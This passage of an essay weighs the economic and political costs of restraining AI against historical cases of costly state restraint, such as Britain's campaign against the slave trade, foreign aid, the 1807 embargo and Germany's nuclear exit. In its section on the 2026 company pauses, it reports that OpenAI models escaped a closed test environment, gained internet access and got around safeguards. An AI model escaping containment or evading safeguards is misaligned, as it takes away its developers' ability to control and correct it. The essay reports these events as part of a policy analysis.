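| Only the rival builds it | −1.9 |
| Both race, with a 15 percent risk | −1.5 |
| Both race, with a 20 percent risk | −2.0 |

With these numbers, our country does best if both countries hold back, even compared with having superintelligence to itself. But if it expects the rival to build superintelligence anyway, and racing raises the risk only to 15 percent, it does better by racing too. If racing raises the risk to 20 percent, it should hold back even though the rival does not.

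The numbers are invented, but the example shows why governments' beliefs about the danger matter. If a government put the risk of building superintelligence alone at 1 percent, the average result would be 0.89 instead of −0.1, and it would have a reason to reject an agreement or cheat on one. Hunt's argument is most persuasive to governments that already take the risk seriously.

### What governments have accepted

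The American government does not appear to share Hunt's view. In September 2026, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He later said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his position mainly to competition with China.

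Trump repeated it on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI almost entirely good and promised to block any global regulation that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. At the same summit, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

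The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk. In September they set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a first meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchange views on risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but none of these measures limits what either country may build.

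The Shenzhen meeting came closer to military restraint. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. Each side gives up little by this promise if its commanders would have kept people involved anyway. It would give up more if faster autonomous weapons began to win battles, and it would then need a way to check that the other side was keeping its word.

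At home, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies in late September and called it morally binding. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and to have internal control teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026. A committee to oversee them is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These measures cost money for staff and audits but do not require any company to slow down.

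American policy could still change. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. Amodei wants Congress to give the government power to halt dangerous models. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

A country that imposed this waiting period alone could quickly use up its lead. If each wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait, a lead of six to twelve months would disappear after two to four generations of models. Each delay would actually be shorter, because people could continue the research without the new model's help.

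### The cost of chip export controls

The United States has accepted a measurable cost to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in its third quarter. It has now stopped these shipments, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. The company gave no reason, but it announced the halt a day after the government tightened its export rules on 16 November.

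The lost sales were about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. At that rate, they would be worth $9.6 billion over a full year, or about 0.03 percent of American GDP, which is less than the 0.05 percent of national income that Britain spent on ships, courts and diplomacy.

The loss could be smaller, because Nvidia may be able to use the same production capacity to supply other customers, much as Liverpool merchants switched from trading slaves to trading cotton. Even without the licensed China sales, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, more than analysts had expected. But the loss could also be larger, because the $2.4 billion leaves out the more advanced chips that China would have bought if the government had allowed it.

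The November rules could hurt other businesses too. They require licences to ship advanced chips to several countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese companies have been renting computing power. Lenders have about $49 billion in loans to data centres in the region, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B*. They would lose all of it only if every data centre failed and had no assets left to sell. China has also threatened countermeasures. It could limit exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

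Realists would not object to these controls. The United States gives up some income in the hope that its rival will lose more, so the policy is not a moral sacrifice in Kaufmann and Pape's sense. The controls may also be temporary for some products. Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer models have overtaken them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

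### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have gone further than governments in slowing their own work. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, when another model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October after eleven days.

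Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment, and it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

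The formula for the cost of a delay gives a rough upper limit on what these pauses cost the country. If the whole American AI industry had stopped for six weeks, and AI would add 1 percentage point a year to growth, the lasting loss would be about 0.1 percent of national income, or 0.03 percent if the stop had lasted eleven days. If AI would add 10 points a year, the losses would be about 1.1 and 0.3 percent, still below the British figure. The actual cost was probably far lower because other companies kept working. Google, for example, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

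For a company that pauses alone, the larger loss may be its position in the market. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though the shares were recovering from a fall the week before.

Anthropic also has something to gain from the rules it wants. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that laws aimed at the richest AI companies would let those companies shape the rules and keep out competitors. A law that imposed the same delay on Anthropic's rivals would also protect the company's position.

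OpenAI's pauses are better evidence for Hunt's argument about control than for the idea of moral sacrifice. The company stopped because its models were getting around its safeguards, and it restarted once it thought it had fixed the problem. It did not need a rival's agreement to do either. Anthropic has also made its restart depend on its own safety and security work, and says it will wait beyond January if that work is not good enough.

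## Other cases in which states gave up large gains

Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was extremely costly. Starting with an extreme case is a sensible way to begin a theory, but it provides very little evidence of how often states make such sacrifices.

### What one extreme case can show

Estimating how often states make large moral sacrifices requires counting the occasions when they could have made one, including those they let pass. Nobody has done this. Kaufmann and Pape mention a few refusals: the Allies did not bomb Auschwitz, the United States left Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers, and no state tried to save Cambodia. The British case alone doesn't show how many such occasions there were. One large sacrifice in 20 occasions would be a rate of 5 percent, while one in 1,000 would be 0.1 percent.

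The ceiling reading, which treats Britain's cost as the most a state will bear, has the opposite problem, because a later action may cost more. Suppose n past costly moral actions and the next one all arise from the same general mix of circumstances. Each of the n + 1 is then equally likely to be the most costly, so the chance that the next one will exceed all the earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). With nine earlier cases, that is 10 percent. The rule doesn't show how much more the next one would cost, and it may not apply to a decision about AI, which could come from quite different circumstances.

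Kaufmann and Pape listed other cases that researchers should examine: the American and French decisions to end slavery, British and Dutch efforts to stop the burning of widows, some instances of decolonisation, and Norway's foreign aid. They thought all but the first almost certainly cost less than the British campaign, which leaves open the possibility that ending slavery cost the United States or France more. Neither would count as a costlier moral action abroad, because both countries were acting in territory they ruled. American slaveholders also never agreed to their loss, and fought a war to avoid it. Of these cases, the article gives a cost only for aid.

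A wider comparison has to include policies that had no moral aim, because few policies with a moral aim have a published cost. States that gave up income for safety or bargaining power also show how large a loss a state can bear.

### Development aid and its recent cuts

Foreign aid is the nearest modern parallel to the British campaign, since most of it is meant for foreigners. Untied aid, which the recipient can spend anywhere, averaged 0.23 percent of national product in 1975–96. With tied aid included, the average was 0.33 percent, which is the better figure to compare with current statistics because they also include tied aid.

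By that measure, donors were about as generous in 2024 as they had been a generation earlier. According to the OECD (2026), the countries in its Development Assistance Committee gave 0.34 percent of their combined national income that year and 0.26 percent, or $174.3 billion, in 2025. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 percent from 2024 to 2025, the largest drop on record.

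The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes three-quarters of the fall to the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9 percent. The German broadcaster DW reports that the United States now gives the least of the 34 donors relative to the size of its economy. Twenty-five other donors also gave less. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark still exceed the United Nations target of 0.7 percent.

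Norway gave 1.03 percent of its national income in aid, slightly more than its average for 1975–96. If Britain's real loss was between 0.4 and 1 percent of national income a year, as seems likely after accounting for re-employment, Norway has been making a sacrifice of about the same size for nearly as long. In that case, the claim that only one case clearly qualifies depends heavily on the printed figure of 1.8 percent for Britain's loss. Norway's record is less impressive in other respects, because some of its aid has been tied, the country is unusually rich, and its aid has not led to disputes with naval powers.

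Governments cut aid in 2025 even though donors' economies grew by 1.7 percent, so economic hardship does not explain the recent cuts. Aid grew by 38 percent across the two oil shocks of the 1970s, according to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), and by 4 percent in 2020, when donors' economies were shrinking. The OECD expects the ratio, measured after loan repayments, to fall to 0.23 percent in 2026 and 0.21 percent by 2028. It names tight budgets, geopolitical tension and pressure to spend more on defence among the causes.

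ZDFheute's *Entwicklungshilfe* (2026) links the American cuts to President Trump's re-election and the closure of the US aid agency that followed. One change of government was enough to end more than half of what had been the world's largest aid programme. No group of voters seems to support American aid as the Dissenters supported the British campaign, which they helped to survive many changes of government.

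Many donors say they are cutting aid to pay for defence. Liang and Tian (2026), in *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance*, find that the savings are small beside the planned increases in military budgets. Germany, for example, spent 0.56 percent of its national income on aid in 2025, and it has promised to raise military spending from 2.3 to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2029, according to Military Times' *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (2026). Even if Germany ended its aid, the savings would cover less than half of that increase. Britain cut its aid by 10.8 percent in 2025, but its military spending also fell that year, by 2 percent.

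Some of the remaining aid also serves the donors' own security. Including loans and money that passed through the European Union, the committee's members gave Ukraine $44.9 billion in 2025 and all of sub-Saharan Africa $29.2 billion. European governments may sympathise with Ukrainians, but they also want Russia to lose. Donors spent another 13 percent of aid on refugees inside their own countries. Without that spending, the 0.26 percent would be about 0.23 percent.

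### The American embargo of 1807–09

In December 1807, nine months after Parliament passed the ban on the slave trade, the United States cut off most of its foreign trade. Britain and France were at war, and both stopped neutral ships. The Royal Navy searched American vessels off the U.S. coast, confiscated cargoes and forced sailors into its service. President Thomas Jefferson did not want to submit or to go to war, so he asked Congress for an embargo. He meant it to keep American ships and crews out of danger, and to hurt Britain enough to make it change its policy.

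The economist Douglas Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, estimates that the embargo cost about 5 percent of America's 1807 national product. His calculation compares prices before and during the embargo:

1. Exports piled up at home, and the prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice fell by about 27 percent. Imports ran short, and their prices rose by about a third.
2. At those new prices, the goods that Americans had imported for their own use in 1807 were worth $113 million. The exports and shipping services that had paid for them were worth $66 million.
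3. The difference, $47 million, is roughly what a normal year of trade would have been worth to Americans during the embargo. It was nearly 7 percent of national product.
4. The actual loss was smaller, because some trade continued and producers switched to goods the country had been importing. Workshops in Philadelphia, for example, made more cloth, glass and soap.

The estimate is uncertain, and Irwin (2001), an earlier version of the same paper, put the loss at 8 percent. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the printed British figure. The lower figure is also enough to disprove the broadest form of the ceiling reading, that no state will choose to lose more than about 2 percent of its income in a year.

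But Congress repealed the embargo in March 1809, after only 14 months. The government had lost more than half of its customs revenue, New England had protested, and Britain had not changed its policy. In total, the embargo cost about 6 percent of one year's income. Britain's sacrifice, at 1.8 percent a year for sixty years, adds up to 108 percent of one year's income. Even at the lower estimates of 0.4 to 1 percent a year, the total is 24 to 60 percent, far more than the embargo cost.

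The American loss was obvious because farmers could see how the embargo had changed the price of flour. Britain's sugar duties, which Parliament also gave up, had a similarly visible cost.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

In 2010 the German government extended the working lives of the country's nuclear reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima power station in Japan. Within months Germany had shut eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

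*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The researchers used hourly power-station records and a machine-learning model to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal-fired power stations and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. More than half of the cost is the value the researchers place on deaths from the extra air pollution.

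The exit would cost 0.06 to 0.17 percent of Germany's 2025 national income, which German aid figures imply was about €4.6 trillion. In the smaller economy of the 2010s, the share was closer to 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Lost income made up less than half of that, and the rest of the estimate is for lives lost. The researchers' working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), gave a higher total, about $12 billion a year.

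Germany gave up nuclear power to protect its own people, so the exit was not a moral sacrifice in Kaufmann and Pape's sense. It may not have made them safer. According to Jarvis and colleagues, policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile. The reactors were no more dangerous in April 2011 than in 2010, but politicians and voters had since seen an accident on television. A state can therefore give up a valuable technology for its own safety even when the evidence of danger is weak, if something has made the danger vivid.

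### Technologies left undeveloped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has collected cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations", in which people had strong incentives to develop a technology but did not. They include geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The best-known example is nuclear power in the United States. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear stations would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20 percent. Safety rules had made new stations so expensive that none of those completed by 2023 was begun between 1978 and 2013.

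By a rough calculation, the United States could have saved about 0.36 percent of GDP a year by building the missing nuclear stations. Americans spend about 2 percent of GDP on electricity, and the stations would have supplied about 36 percent of it. The calculation generously assumes that they would have done so at half the price. It leaves out the deaths from burning coal instead. Judging by the German study, preventing those deaths could have been worth more than the savings.

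No one seems to have published an estimate of what holding back from the other technologies on the list cost as a share of national income. These cases show that people sometimes hold back from a useful technology, often for decades, but not that they have held back from anything as valuable as advanced AI might be.

The list also includes only cases where restraint succeeded, so it can't show how often attempts at restraint fail. Some of its examples are less tempting than they appear. Nobody would earn much by cooling the whole planet, because people would benefit whether or not they paid. A state can also appear to hold back when it has not. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them in secret.

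Another objection is that AI would be harder to restrain than a power station, because software is easy to copy and researchers can work on it from anywhere. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would eventually need something like a worldwide police state, because better methods would let people build powerful AI with less and less computing power. He accepted that ordinary regulation might hold for about fifty years. The usual reply is that those methods would improve more slowly under a pause, since talent and money would leave a field whose products nobody could sell. Both arguments are plausible, and we can't settle the question from the historical examples, because few of those technologies could be copied as easily as software.

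### The pandemic closures of 2020

The closures of 2020 are the largest recent case of governments stopping profitable activity. According to the OECD, output shrank by 4.1 percent in 2020, then grew by 6.3 percent in 2021 and 3.3 percent in 2022. If it would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, it was 6 percent below its normal path in 2020, 2 percent below in 2021 and 1 percent below in 2022. The three shortfalls add up to about 9 percent of one year's income.

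This is an upper estimate of what governments chose to give up, because it includes the pandemic's other effects on the economy, such as illness and voluntary caution. Government spending, however, raised output. The closures alone therefore probably cost well below 6 percent, although that could still have exceeded Britain's yearly cost.

The closures involved some sacrifice for others, since young people gave up schooling and jobs mainly to protect the old. But the old were their compatriots, and often their relatives. Governments did much less for foreigners. Health spending during the pandemic raised total aid by 15 percent between 2019 and 2021, according to the OECD. That increase was worth less than 0.05 percent of national income, since total aid was about 0.3 percent.

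### Sacrifices for strangers and for safety

The table gives annual costs as percentages of national income. For Britain, it gives the printed figure first, then the range that allows for re-employment.

| Case | Cost | Duration | Intended beneficiaries | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British suppression campaign | 1.8 (or 0.4–1) | 60 years | Enslaved Africans | Only in part, on sugar |
| Aid, all major donors | 0.26 in 2025 | Since about 1950 | People in poorer countries | Cut by 23 percent in 2025 |
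| Aid, Norway | 1.03 in 2025 | About 50 years near this level | People in poorer countries | No |
| American embargo | 5 | 14 months | American sailors and shipowners | Repealed in 1809 |
| German nuclear exit | 0.1–0.3, mostly deaths | Since 2011 | Germans | Completed in 2023 |
| American nuclear power | Up to 0.36 | Since the late 1970s | Americans | In part, since 2013 |
| Pandemic closures | Under 6 in 2020 | Up to about 2 years | The country's own citizens | Lifted |

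The sacrifices states made for foreigners were small each year but lasted for decades. The two largest yearly losses came from policies meant to protect a country's own people, and governments quickly dropped both policies.

Defence is the main exception, since states spend heavily and permanently on it. World military spending was 2.5 percent of GDP in 2025, the highest share since 2009, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in Altiorem's *Trends in world military expenditure series*. SIPRI (2026) reports that twelve of the fifteen largest spenders raised their budgets that year. Ukraine spent 40 percent of its GDP on its armed forces, according to figures in European Pravda's *SIPRI: Europe becomes global driver in military spending* (2026). It could afford this partly because foreign aid equal to about a fifth of its GDP helped pay for other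 things. Even so, no state has come close to spending that much to protect foreigners.

If a government banned superintelligence so that its own people would survive, the ban would fall outside Kaufmann and Pape's definition of costly international moral action, and it could be easier to pass than the British case suggests. The people it protected would have votes, unlike enslaved Africans. Its supporters would not need to persuade anyone to care about strangers or to think their own society corrupt. If most politicians believed in the danger, they would have their own reason to act and would not need a bargain with a moral minority. Many abolitionists also appealed to more than sympathy, warning that God would punish Britain.

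This advantage depends on how many people believe in the danger. Suppose a ban is worth the lost gains to anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe above 2 percent. If 40 percent of legislators put the risk at 10 percent and the other 60 percent put it at 1 percent, their average estimate is 4.6 percent, more than twice the threshold, but the ban still loses the vote by 60 to 40. The worried minority would then have to bargain for the ban as the abolitionists did, and the majority would see it as giving up large gains to satisfy people with mistaken fears.

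How distant a danger seems also matters. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but German military spending stayed below 2 percent of GDP for another ten years. It passed that level in 2025, for the first time since 1990, after Russia had invaded the rest of Ukraine. In both defence and nuclear policy, Germany responded more to events than to warnings. Likewise, OpenAI paused its training in 2026 after its models had escaped their limits, while governments that had heard only predictions of something worse did not require any company to slow down. A serious accident could change their position within months, as Fukushima did in Germany, but advocates of a ban most fear a danger that might leave no chance to respond.

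Defence spending is also a weaker precedent than its size suggests. It gives a state more power and pays firms and workers at home, while a halt to AI would take away both power and business. The embargo and the closures are more like a halt, because governments stopped people from doing profitable things. But neither lasted long, and a ban on superintelligence might have to last for decades while its yearly cost grew. During the pandemic, people could also see deaths rise and fall. A successful ban would prevent a disaster nobody had seen, so people who doubted the danger would have no reason to change their minds.
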